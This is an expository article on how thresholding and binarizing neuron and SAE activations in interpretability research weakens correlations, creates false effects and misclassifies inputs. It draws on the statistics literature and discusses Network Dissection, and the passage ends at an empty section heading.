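# The hidden costs of thresholding and binarizing activations in interpretability research

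## Activations, thresholds and what a cut does to a correlation

Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network do. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, and researchers look for meaning in those numbers. One might rise when a photograph contains snow, another when a sentence is in French. The numbers vary by degree, but much published work first converts them to yes-or-no labels. A researcher picks a value, treats everything above it as "on" and everything below it as "off", and then describes, scores or counts whatever is on.

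Statisticians call this step dichotomizing, while machine learning researchers usually call it thresholding or binarizing. The chosen value is the threshold or cut. Binarized results are easier to display and to compare with human labels, which also tend to be yes-or-no. But the step discards information, and psychologists and medical statisticians have spent decades working out how much. How well their results apply to neural networks depends on how closely activations resemble the variables they studied. Some activations may really have only two states, and a well-placed cut between those states loses little or no information.

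### Neurons, channels and features

An activation is the number that one part of a network outputs for one input. The simplest such part is a neuron, which multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron outputs either zero or a positive number of any size. Other functions can output slightly negative values.

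Image networks often group neurons into channels. A channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of activations, one per position. A researcher can keep the grid or reduce it to a single number, such as its average or maximum.

Single neurons often react to several unrelated things, which is one reason many researchers now prefer to study sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and each feature has its own activation. Training pushes the features to be active rarely, so a typical feature's activation is zero on most inputs.

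Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call all of these "units" in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. A unit can be any function that turns an input into a single number, including a weighted combination of many neurons. Running a unit over a collection of inputs gives a list of activations, one per input. In their view, an explanation such as "snow" should approximate the function from input to activation, so that a reader can predict which inputs produce high values and which do not.

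That goal concerns the full range of activation. Yet they write that perhaps the most common way to check an explanation is to show human raters only the inputs with high activations and ask whether the explanation fits them. To express this check mathematically, they need a function that converts activations into ones and zeros, with a one for each value in the top few percent. The raters aren't told whether an input had the highest activation or barely passed the cutoff.

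### Three cuts on one neuron

To see how the common cuts work, suppose that a neuron in an image network activates more strongly the more snow there is in an image patch. A researcher has ten patches from different photographs and knows how much of each patch is snow.

| Patch | Snow cover | Activation | In the mask (above 3.8) | In the top 2 | Firing (above 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
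| B | 70% | 4.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 3.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 60% | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 50% | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 60% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 30% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 20% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| I | 30% | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 10% | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An activation mask marks every place where the activation exceeds a chosen value. These places are locations in the picture for an image model and tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model. With the cut at 3.8, patches A, B and C fall inside the mask. C and D receive opposite labels although their activations differ by only 0.2, while A and C receive the same label although theirs differ by 2.1.

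A top-k list fixes the number of examples, so the activation cutoff depends on what else is in the collection. Here k is 2, and the list holds A and B. If the researcher added a thousand snowier patches, both would probably drop out, although the neuron would not have changed.

A firing threshold treats any activation above zero as active. This is appealing because zero looks like a natural boundary, particularly for units that output exactly zero on most inputs. On these ten patches, the threshold puts H, which has an activation of 0.3 and a little snow, in the same class as A.

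The correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.93 between snow cover and the neuron's raw activations. On the same patches, replacing the activations with the mask column lowers it to 0.78, and replacing them with either the top-2 column or the firing column lowers it to 0.59.

### The attenuation formula

Statisticians call this kind of shrinkage attenuation, and an exact formula gives its size in one important case. Barbiero (2025), in *On the ratio between point-polyserial and polyserial correlations for non-normal bivariate distributions*, credits the formula to Karl Pearson, who published it in 1909.

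Let X be the activation and Y the quantity a researcher wants to relate it to, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We assume they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, so each has a bell-shaped distribution and a scatter plot of the two forms an ellipse. Then Y = rX + e, where e has mean 0 and is independent of X. Cutting X at z gives a binary variable B, which equals 1 when X exceeds z and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of inputs above the cut.

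Because Y has mean zero, the covariance of B and Y is just the average of B × Y. The e part averages out, which leaves r times the average of B × X. That average is the integral of xφ(x) from z upwards, where φ is the normal density, and since the derivative of −φ(x) is xφ(x), the integral comes to φ(z). The covariance is therefore rφ(z). Dividing it by the standard deviation of B, which is √(p(1 − p)), and by that of Y, which is 1, gives

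correlation after the cut = r × φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)).

The multiplier depends only on where the cut falls, not on r. It is largest at the median and symmetric around it, so a cut that leaves 10% of the cases above it reduces the correlation by the same factor as one that leaves 10% below.

The same multiplier determines how much more data a researcher needs after a cut. The chance of detecting a correlation depends roughly on r times the square root of the number of cases, so to keep that chance the same, the researcher must divide the original number of cases by the square of the multiplier.

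| Share above the cut | Cut, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of the correlation kept | A correlation of 0.30 becomes | Cases needed for equal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.6 times as many |
| 16% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 2.9 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 14 times |
| 0.5% | 2.58 | 0.205 | 0.06 | 24 times |
| 0.2% | 2.88 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 50 times |

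The lower rows matter most for interpretability because researchers in that field tend to set thresholds far out in the tail. For example, Network Dissection, a well-known method for labelling neurons in image networks, builds its masks from the top 0.5% of a unit's activations.

Needing 24 times as many cases is probably a minor problem where inputs are free and a computer labels them, but it is a serious one where people have to rate each example. More data also doesn't correct the estimated correlation, which stays at a fifth of its original value. This distorts comparisons between units. Suppose two neurons track a concept equally well, but a fixed threshold leaves 10% of the first neuron's activations above the cut and 1% of the second's. After the cut, the first will seem to have more than twice the correlation of the second, only because the threshold fell at a different point in each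 distribution.

### What the loss looks like in practice

The psychologist Jacob Cohen showed researchers who routinely split questionnaire scores into "high" and "low" how much statistical power they were losing. In *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983), he considered a true correlation of 0.30 and a sample of 80 people. With the original scores, the study has a power of 0.78, meaning a 78% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level. Splitting the scores at the mean lowers the power to 0.57, which is the same as keeping the original scores but studying only 50 people. Reaching a power of 0.80 takes 84 people with the original scores and 133 with the split ones.

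Cohen also looked at cuts one standard deviation from the mean, which researchers often choose to isolate "extreme" or "clear-cut" cases. With these cuts, power falls to 0.43, equivalent to losing 55% of the sample. In his example from psychiatry, researchers would count a symptom as present only at the most severe point of a rating scale, to make sure it was really there. Anyone who looks only at a neuron's strongest activations is being careful in the same way, and the table shows that this greatly reduces power. According to Cohen, plots of such scales against other variables are almost always linear, so the milder ratings carry information too.

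MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, showed how splitting a variable can change a study's conclusion. They drew 50 cases from a simulated population with a correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03, and a researcher would normally report a relation. When they split one variable at its median, the correlation dropped to 0.21 and the p-value rose to 0.15, so the researcher would report no clear evidence of a relation. Splitting the second variable as well lowered the correlation to 0.06. For samples of 50 from this population, splitting one variable lowers the power from 0.84 to 0.63, the same power as an unsplit sample of 32.

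Interpretability researchers often compare a binarized activation with a binarized concept, so both variables are split. Splitting both at the mean changes a correlation of r to 2 arcsin(r)/π, as MacCallum and colleagues showed in correcting Cohen, who had assumed that the multiplier of 0.80 applies twice. The two rules give similar results for weak correlations (0.40 falls to 0.25 under Cohen's rule and 0.26 under the corrected one) but diverge for strong ones, and under the corrected rule a perfect correlation remains perfect after both splits.

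A cut can produce a higher correlation than the raw values by chance, so a higher correlation is not enough reason to keep the cut. A median split always lowers the correlation in the population, but in simulations by MacCallum and colleagues it sometimes raised the correlation in the sample. This happens more often when the sample is small or the relation is weak. With a true correlation of 0.10 and samples of 50, the split raised the sample correlation in 4,126 of 10,000 trials. With a true correlation of 0.30 and samples of 300, it did so in 434 trials.

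They also addressed the defence that the exact score is noisy while "high" and "low" can be trusted. They found that a median split reduced a measure's reliability (the share of its variance that reflects real differences rather than error) from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how the true score is defined. The defence seems even weaker for neural networks, where the same input gives essentially the same activation every time. Any noise would have to come from elsewhere, such as other concepts that slightly raise or lower the unit's activation.

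The best-known example with real data comes from medicine. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, reanalysed a trial of the drug azathioprine in primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. Using records from 207 patients, 105 of whom had died, they predicted survival from age, treatment, two yes-or-no findings about the liver, and the level of bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. The model explained 46.5% of the variation in outcome with age and bilirubin split at their medians, 49.4% with the most favourable cuts they could find by searching the data, and 60.8% with both variables left continuous.

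Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, brought the 31% figure to a wide audience in a one-page note for doctors. The note mentions only bilirubin, though the original comparison split age as well. The original researchers also acknowledged that their figures were slight overestimates, because they chose the form of the continuous model using the same data. Neither caveat changes the result much. Part of the continuous model's advantage came from the shape of the relationship. The risk of death rose with the logarithm of bilirubin, steeply at first and then more slowly, and a single step cannot fit that curve. The statistician Frank Harrell makes the same objection more generally in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Problems Caused by Categorizing Continuous Variables*. A cut assumes that the outcome is constant within each group and jumps at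 the boundary, which he considers far less reasonable, in most cases, than assuming a straight line.

### Where the formula stops applying

The table assumes that activations are normally distributed and that the other quantity depends on them linearly. Cohen thought moderate departures from normality hardly mattered for psychological data, where he expected the true multipliers to be 1% to 15% higher than the formula gives. He acknowledged that a cut could even raise a correlation if the relation was a step function or the distribution was extremely skewed, but he thought such data were uncommon in his field.

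Activations that don't follow a bell curve are fairly common in neural networks. An SAE feature may be zero on 99% of inputs, and a neuron with a rectified linear output can also be zero on many inputs. For such units the first assumption fails, and the table can be very wrong.

Barbiero notes that, as long as the relation is linear, the multiplier equals the correlation between the variable and its own binarized copy, and a researcher can calculate this for any distribution. If activations follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a long tail of large ones, a cut at the median keeps 0.69 of the correlation, less than in the normal case. (Squared, this gives the 48% efficiency that Royston and colleagues quote for exponential predictors, against 65% for normal ones.) Cuts far out in the tail keep more than in the normal case, because they single out the large values,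 which account for much of the variation. A cut at the top 1% keeps 0.46 of the correlation, compared with 0.27 in the table, and a cut at the top 0.5% keeps 0.38, compared with 0.205.

When a feature is active on 1% of inputs and exactly zero on the rest, the loss from a cut at zero depends on how much the active values vary. If their standard deviation equals their mean, the binarized feature keeps 0.71 of the correlation. If it is half the mean, the feature keeps 0.89, and if all the active values are equal, the cut loses nothing. Rarity by itself reduces the correlation very little in this case. MacCallum and colleagues describe a similar pattern in data on people as one of the few settings where they would accept a split. When people are asked how many cigarettes they smoke a day, a large group will answer zero. Splitting smokers from non-smokers is then reasonable, though it still discards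 the difference between a light smoker and a heavy one.

The other variable can break the assumptions too. Concept labels are often yes-or-no facts, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. If the activations for each answer are normally distributed, their mixture is not. A cut can then raise the correlation with the label or remove most of it, depending on where it falls. *On the correlation of a naturally and an artificially dichotomized variable* (Ulrich and Wirtz, 2004) gives an example in which the two groups have means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With groups of equal size, the graded variable correlates 0.80 with the label. A cut at 2, halfway between the means, gives 0.82, while a cut at 6 gives only 0.22. When just 5% of cases carry the label, the graded correlation is 0.50 and a cut at 4 raises it to 0.65.

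A cut can raise a correlation even when the data don't form two groups. Barbiero computed the multiplier for pairs of exponential variables that are most closely related at low values, and found that a median split could raise a weak correlation by more than a fifth. In such cases the multiplier also depends on the strength of the original relation, so no single table can list it.

Tests on real networks suggest that binarizing makes it harder to identify the correct explanation of a unit, though by less than the bottom rows of the table might imply. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose role was already known, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, and measured how well different scoring formulas ranked the correct explanation of each unit above the wrong ones. A perfect formula would score 1. Plain correlation, computed on the raw activations, averaged 0.88. Among the formulas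 that reduce both the activations and the concept labels to ones and zeros, none did better than intersection over union (the overlap of two sets divided by everything they jointly cover), which averaged 0.81 even after the researchers had tuned its threshold on a separate sample of units. They attribute the gap to lost information and to the difficulty of finding one threshold that suits every neuron. That is plausible, but the formulas differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of binarizing. Spearman correlation, which uses the rank order of all the activations and needs no threshold on them, averaged only 0.09, because its score is largely determined by the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept.

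## How cutting creates false effects and misclassification, and when it helps

Binarizing data can create relations that do not exist and exaggerate ones that do, unless a study relates only two variables and the researcher fixes the cut in advance. Some researchers assume that a relation still visible after binarizing must be strong, because the cut made it harder to find. That assumption is reasonable only under those two conditions.

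### False effects from a split control variable

The psychologists Scott Maxwell and Harold Delaney showed in 1993 that splitting two correlated predictors at their medians can make one of them appear to influence an outcome when it doesn't. In *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996) found that splitting only the predictor that does influence the outcome can produce an even larger false effect.

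Their numerical example can be restated with a neuron and two concepts. Suppose that, across a collection of photographs, a neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.7 with the amount of snow. Snowy photographs often show mountains too, so the amounts of snow and mountain have a correlation of 0.5. Mountains have no effect of their own on the neuron, but because they accompany snow, the amount of mountain still has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 with the activation.

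A researcher who suspects that snow explains the link can compute a partial correlation. This is the correlation between mountains and activation after subtracting from each whatever the amount of snow predicts:

partial correlation = (r(M,A) − r(S,A) × r(S,M)) / √((1 − r(S,A)²)(1 − r(S,M)²)),

where S is snow, M is mountains and A is the activation. With the graded values, the top of the fraction is 0.35 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, and the researcher correctly concludes that mountains add nothing.

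If the researcher has only a yes-or-no snow label, split at the median, the attenuation formula shrinks the two correlations that involve snow to 0.56 and 0.40, while the correlation between mountains and activation stays at 0.35. The numerator becomes 0.35 − 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.13, and the partial correlation is 0.17. Photographs with the same "snowy" label still differ in how much snow they contain, and those with more snow tend to have more mountain, so the amount of mountain provides information about snow that is missing from the label.

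The formulas of Vargha and colleagues give the result for every combination of splits:

| Variables split at the median | Apparent effect of mountains (partial correlation) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Activation | 0 |
| Mountains | 0 |
| Mountains and activation | 0.01 |
| Snow | 0.17 |
| Snow and mountains | 0.12 |
| Snow and activation | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.08 |

Binarizing the activation does almost no harm here as long as snow stays graded. The false effect appears when the researcher binarizes the control variable, which in interpretability can also be an activation. For instance, a researcher might ask whether a second neuron carries any information about snow beyond what the first carries. If the researcher binarizes the first neuron's activation, the second neuron will seem to add information even when it only follows the first.

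Cutting far from the median makes the false effect larger. If the snow label applies only to the snowiest 0.5% of photographs, controlling for it removes so little of snow's influence that mountains keep a partial correlation of 0.34, almost the full 0.35. Collecting more data makes the false effect more likely to be declared significant. With the median split, a standard test would declare it significant roughly four times in ten on 100 photographs and about eight times in ten on 300. Although a large sample can make up for lost power, it makes this wrong conclusion nearly certain.

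Medical statisticians call this problem residual confounding. Altman and Royston warn that adjusting for a split version of a confounding variable may leave a substantial part of the confounding in place.

### Picking the cut that gives the best result

Researchers who haven't fixed the cut in advance may be tempted to try several and keep the one with the clearest result, especially when nobody knows where the right cut lies. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, called this the minimum p-value approach. They found 19 different cuts in the literature for one breast cancer marker, the S-phase fraction, which is the share of tumour cells copying their DNA. Drawing on that article and several others, Royston and colleagues put the resulting false-positive rate at around 25% to 50%, when it should be 5%.

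Simulations give similar figures. Polley and Dignam (2021), in *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers*, generated a marker and an unrelated survival time. In each simulated study of 300 patients, they tried a series of cuts, leaving out the top and bottom tenth of the marker's range, and kept the one with the smallest p-value. The result was significant in 37.3% of the studies with 50 candidate cuts and in 43.3% with 300. The number of patients made hardly any difference.

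Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, ran the same kind of test on real data. They had S-phase measurements for 109 breast cancer patients, and the best cut, at 10.7%, separated patients with good outcomes from those with bad outcomes (p = 0.007). They then shuffled the measurements among the patients, which destroys any real relation between measurement and outcome, and searched for the best cut again. In 44 of 100 shuffled datasets, the best cut gave a significant result.

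It is possible to correct the p-value for the search. Let z be the normal score that corresponds to the smallest p-value, φ the normal density, and ε the share of cases at each end that the search leaves out. Then

corrected p = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(z)/z.

For the real S-phase data, where ε was 0.1, the formula raises the p-value from 0.007 to 0.123, so the evidence for the marker almost disappears. Applied to the shuffled datasets, it reduced the number of significant results from 44 to 5, the number expected by chance. With the same ε, the smallest p-value must be about 0.002 or less for the corrected one to fall below 0.05.

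Searching for the best cut also inflates the size of the effect, and correcting the p-value does not fix this. None of the 100 shuffled datasets gave an estimate near zero, although the true effect was zero in all of them. In a separate simulation with no real effect, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 59.5% of the time. In the liver disease trial, Royston and colleagues found that the best cut for age, after adjusting for other factors, was 65 years, and that patients above it seemed to have 4.2 times the risk of death. When they chose the cut on a random half of the patients and applied it to the other half, and did this 50 times, the typical estimate was 1.8. The best cut was also unstable, falling to 45 years without the adjustment.

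Polley and Dignam recommend applying the chosen cut to independent data, which they call the best approach and clearly unbiased. Oikarinen and colleagues did this when they tuned the thresholds of their scoring formulas on a separate sample of units. A researcher who tries the top 5%, 1% and 0.5% of a neuron's activations and reports whichever best fits the explanation has not tested that cut on independent data. Trying three cuts inflates the false-positive rate much less than trying fifty, but a project that repeats the choice for thousands of neurons can still produce many false positives.

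Fixing a percentile beforehand avoids the bias that comes from searching for a cutoff, but it doesn't rule out false effects. In the snow and mountain example, the researcher specified the median in advance and still found one. According to the guidelines in *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a split at the median or another pre-specified percentile does not introduce bias, but this is true only of bias from the search.

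### Cases on the wrong side

A cut also puts some cases in the wrong class, most of them close to the cut. Suppose a measurement has a reliability of 0.9, which most researchers would be pleased with. Then 10% of its variance is error, and its correlation with the true value is √0.9, or about 0.95. If both are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the chance that they fall on opposite sides of their medians is arccos(ρ)/π, which follows from the formula that Vargha and colleagues use for median splits. In this example, a median split would put about 10% of cases in the wrong class.

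For a neuron, the error can be whatever other concepts add to the activation. For example, a snow neuron that also responds weakly to white walls will sometimes exceed its threshold because of a wall. If error is defined this way, a reliability of 0.9 means that snow accounts for 90% of the variance in the neuron's activation, which would make the neuron unusually selective.

For cuts in the tail, the overall error rate is misleadingly low. With the same reliability and a cut at the top 1%, fewer than one input in a hundred gets the wrong label, because nearly all inputs are far below the cut. But about a third of the inputs above the cut do not belong to the true top 1%. A researcher who examines only the inputs above the cut will therefore see a much higher share of errors than someone who splits the same activations at the median.

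Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, simulated 1,000 people taking the same test twice. When the two scores had a correlation of 0.9, only 76% of those in the top or bottom quarter the first time were there the second time. With a correlation of 0.8, which they considered more realistic for psychology, the figure was 69%.

In 1991 the epidemiologist Katherine Flegal and colleagues pointed out that cutting a measurement into categories generally misclassifies some groups more than others, even when the original measurement error is the same for every group. Cases closer to the cut are more likely to land on the wrong side, and one group may have more of these cases than another. This makes the misclassification harder to handle than if it affected all groups equally.

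Suppose a neuron's snow signal averages one standard deviation above the cut for photographs of ski resorts and one below it for photographs of city streets, and that other concepts add noise of half a standard deviation to both. Among resort photographs whose snow signal is really below the cut, the noise pushes 22% above it. Among such street photographs, the same amount of noise pushes only 7% above it, because most of them are much further below the cut.

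Cutting a measurement into two classes produces different error rates in two groups whenever their underlying values differ, and researchers are usually looking for such a difference. The cut therefore breaks the assumption of equal error rates behind a rule that epidemiologists often rely on. Under that rule, random misclassification into two classes can only weaken an association, so any association that remains must be real.

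### Studying only the extremes

Since the errors cluster around the cut, an obvious response is to drop the middle of the range and compare only clear cases. Psychologists call this the extreme groups approach. Preacher and colleagues trace it to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the 5 most and 6 least intelligent children in a class of 32.

The approach inflates correlations by an amount that is easy to derive. Take Y = rX + e from the previous section, where e has variance 1 − r². Selecting cases by their value of X leaves the slope r and the variance of e unchanged, but it changes the spread of X. Let u be the standard deviation of X in the selected sample divided by its standard deviation in the population. In the sample, the covariance of X and Y is ru², and the variance of Y is r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

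r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If X is normally distributed, the formula gives these values:

| Cases kept | u | A correlation of 0.10 becomes | A correlation of 0.30 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Top and bottom third | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Top and bottom quarter | 1.36 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Top and bottom 10% | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Top and bottom 1% | 2.68 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

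By the same formula, a sample with less spread than the population gives a smaller correlation. If a researcher looks only at the top 1% of activations, u is about 0.31 and a correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.10. The same neuron and concept can give 0.10, 0.30 or 0.64 depending on which inputs the researcher includes. Samples that mix a neuron's strongest examples with random ones also have more spread than the population, so correlations from them need the same caution.

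Psychologists have long worried that this leads people to overrate small effects. In East Carolina University's *Dichotomizing Continuous Variables*, the psychologist Werner Wittmann recalls that the personality researcher Hans Eysenck often used extreme groups. Others who later studied the full range failed to replicate his results or found much weaker ones. A researcher who knows u can undo the inflation by substituting r′ for r and 1/u for u in the formula, which returns the original correlation. Preacher and colleagues had not seen any recent study that did this.

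Choosing cases with extreme values of X is useful when measuring Y is expensive and the budget covers a fixed number of cases, because it makes a linear relation easier to detect. Earlier work that Preacher and colleagues review puts the best choice at roughly the top and bottom 27%. This could suit an interpretability project that pays people to rate examples, because ratings cost more than activations. Researchers can then find out whether a relation exists and which direction it has, and if it is linear, they can estimate its slope without bias. They cannot judge the strength of the relation from the correlation, or detect whether it bends or disappears in the part of the range they left out.

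None of this justifies discarding the middle scores from data already collected, because doing so usually lowers power. Preacher and colleagues also reject the idea that middle scores are less reliable. In their example of a 15-item questionnaire, reliability was 0.42 within the middle half of the range and 0.35 within each outer quarter. It rose to 0.88 when the two outer quarters were combined, above the 0.81 for the whole range, but only because removing the middle artificially increased the spread of scores.

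They also see no reason to turn the extreme groups into "high" and "low" labels afterwards, since fitting a line to the actual values gives more power. If a researcher insists on two labels, the outer thirds are still better than a median split. The statistician Gary McClelland calculates in the East Carolina discussion that the outer thirds keep about 79% of the information about the slope, even though they drop a third of the cases, while a median split keeps 64%.

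### The dispute over median splits

The best-known recent defence of binarizing comes from marketing research. In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) argued that journals had become too strict. They pointed out that the dataset behind Maxwell and Delaney's warning had only 16 cases, and that one predictor correlated at 0.996 with the outcome. To test more ordinary conditions, they simulated 375 combinations of sample size and correlations, with 10,000 samples each. In every sample, they split the first predictor and looked at what happened to the second.

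When the predictors were uncorrelated, the median split did not change the second predictor's average coefficient. At a correlation of 0.3, the split raised it from 0.230 to 0.256, and at a correlation of 0.5, from 0.199 to 0.242. Iacobucci and colleagues considered these increases negligible. In a second simulation, they combined a median split with a factor that the experimenter assigns at random, such as which advertisement a person sees, and found no false effects. They concluded that a median split is acceptable in experiments of this kind, but recommended keeping the variable continuous when predictors are correlated.

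Gary McClelland and colleagues replied in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015). They disputed the conceptual arguments and reported technical errors in the simulations.

Even taken at face value, the simulations give little support to binarizing in interpretability. The increase of 0.043 is an average over many combinations, including those in which the first predictor is unrelated to the outcome and so has no effect that splitting could shift to the second. In the snow and mountain example, which uses exact formulas rather than a dataset of 16 cases, the same coefficient rises from 0 to 0.15. Iacobucci and colleagues also argued that an effect of 0.043 would rarely reach significance in a typical behavioural study. But a neural network can process 10,000 inputs quickly, and in a sample of that size a false effect of 0.043 would be about four standard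 errors from zero. Concepts in natural images and text are also usually correlated. The defence of binarizing applies best to tests in which the researcher constructs the inputs and varies each concept independently.

Their claim that a median split is "absolutely as good as" a continuous variable when predictors are uncorrelated also fits poorly with their own results. In that case, the split reduced the first predictor's coefficient from 0.300 to 0.240, the usual loss of a fifth. They suggest making up for the lost power with a larger sample. That is often feasible, but the main reason left for splitting is then simplicity.

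### Skewed variables and curved relations

David Streiner's *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) generally criticises splitting continuous variables into categories, but accepts it when a variable is highly skewed or its relation to another variable is nonlinear. Both conditions are common for neurons, so this exception could justify a lot of thresholding.

Skew alone doesn't seem to be a good enough reason to split a variable. In the East Carolina discussion, McClelland says that he and Julie Irwin had examined skewed predictors and found that splitting them was still a bad idea. A long tail of large values can give a few cases too much influence, but taking logarithms or ranks reduces that influence without reducing the data to two classes. Skew caused by a large number of zeros is different, because the zeros may form a real group.

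A nonlinear relation can be a reason to avoid a cut. Polley and Dignam describe a study of 605 patients with an aggressive form of breast cancer, in which the risk of death followed a curve as the ratio of two types of white blood cell increased. In a model with a curved term, the association had a p-value below 0.0001. After a median split, the p-value was 0.27 and the association seemed to disappear. The exception is a relation that is a single step, where Vargha and colleagues accept that a split can give the same answer as the graded variable.

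### When there really are two states

Cutting a variable is most justified when the variable reflects membership of two real classes. Altman and Royston see no general reason to expect such classes in medicine, or to expect the boundary to fall at the median if they exist. Preacher and colleagues have similar doubts about psychology, and add that researchers usually assume the classes exist without testing for them. These judgments are about blood tests and personality scales, and the question is more open for activations because training can push a network's units towards being either on or off.

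Suppose a concept appears in 1% of inputs, and a unit's activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 5 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The two distributions hardly overlap, so the activation is enough to tell almost perfectly which inputs contain the concept.

The raw correlation between activation and concept is still only 0.45. Because the concept is so rare, the difference between the states contributes only 0.01 × 0.99 × 5² = 0.25 to the variance of the activation, while the variation within the states contributes 1. The concept therefore explains 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that. Most of the remaining variance comes from small fluctuations in the 99% of inputs where the concept is absent.

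A cut removes these fluctuations. Placing it at 2.5, halfway between the states, catches 99.4% of the inputs with the concept and wrongly includes 0.6% of those without it. This raises the correlation to 0.78. The correlation would be higher if inputs without the concept were less common. They are 99% of all inputs, so the 0.6% wrongly included make up more than a third of everything above the cut. Raising the cut reduces these errors, but raising it too far starts to exclude inputs that have the concept.

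| Cut | Inputs with the concept above the cut | Inputs without it above the cut | Correlation with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw activation) | – | – | 0.45 |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100% | 16% | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.78 |
| 3.5 | 93% | 0.02% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 50% | below 0.001% | 0.71 |
| 6 | 16% | below 0.001% | 0.40 |

So the benefit depends heavily on where the cut is placed, and a cut at zero is far worse than no cut, even though the unit has two clear states. A cut at a fixed percentile can also miss the boundary between them. If a concept appears in 0.1% of inputs and the mask always contains the top 0.5%, at least four-fifths of the inputs in the mask lack the concept, however cleanly the unit separates the two groups.

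The raw correlation is lower because a straight line describes a jump between two states poorly, not because the raw activation contains less information than the binarized one. In this example, logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the raw activations, would do at least as well as the best cut and would not require choosing a threshold.

Cutting loses useful information when the size of the activation matters. Suppose, in the same example, that the concept is still present in 1% of inputs but its amount varies, shifting the activation by 2.5 to 7.5 standard deviations, with all values equally likely. A cut at 2.5 still raises the activation's correlation with the concept's presence from 0.44 to 0.74. Among the inputs that contain the concept, however, it lowers the correlation with the concept's amount from 0.82 to 0.38. Binarizing this unit therefore helps a researcher who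 only wants to detect the concept, but one who wants to know what the unit represents would miss that its activation is graded, and could not discover the mistake from the binarized data.

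## Network Dissection: image neurons reduced to binary masks

The top-0.5% cut comes from *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues measured how many of an image network's units (channels) match concepts people recognise. The method turns each channel's grid of activations into a mask and compares it with image regions already labelled, for example, as "dog" or "wood".

### From activation map to label

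The comparison needs images with labels for many concepts. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into one called Broden, which has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts include scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at the same time. Scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

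The procedure for each unit has six steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images and find the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. This is the unit's cut.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches the cut. These pixels form the mask.
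5. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the mask and the concept, adding up pixels across all images before dividing.
6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

Bau and colleagues then count how many different concepts a layer's detectors cover, so twenty units that all detect dogs add only one to the count. They call this the number of unique detectors and use it to compare the interpretability of layers and networks.

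The last convolutional layer of VGG16, a common image network, has a 14 by 14 grid of positions, so a 0.5% mask keeps about one position per image on average. Strong activations tend to cluster in the same images, so many images have no positions in the mask.

In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi used the same threshold but also scored each image separately. They found that the best single unit for a concept such as "dog" or "train" had an IoU of zero on many images containing that concept, often because no activation exceeded the threshold. From the mask alone, a researcher cannot tell whether the unit did not respond to the concept in those images or responded moderately.

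Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether the label described most of them. The units came from AlexNet and were ones that people had already managed to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These results decently support the later layer's labels as descriptions of its strongest activations, but the raters had no information about weaker ones.

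### How the size of the mask limits the score

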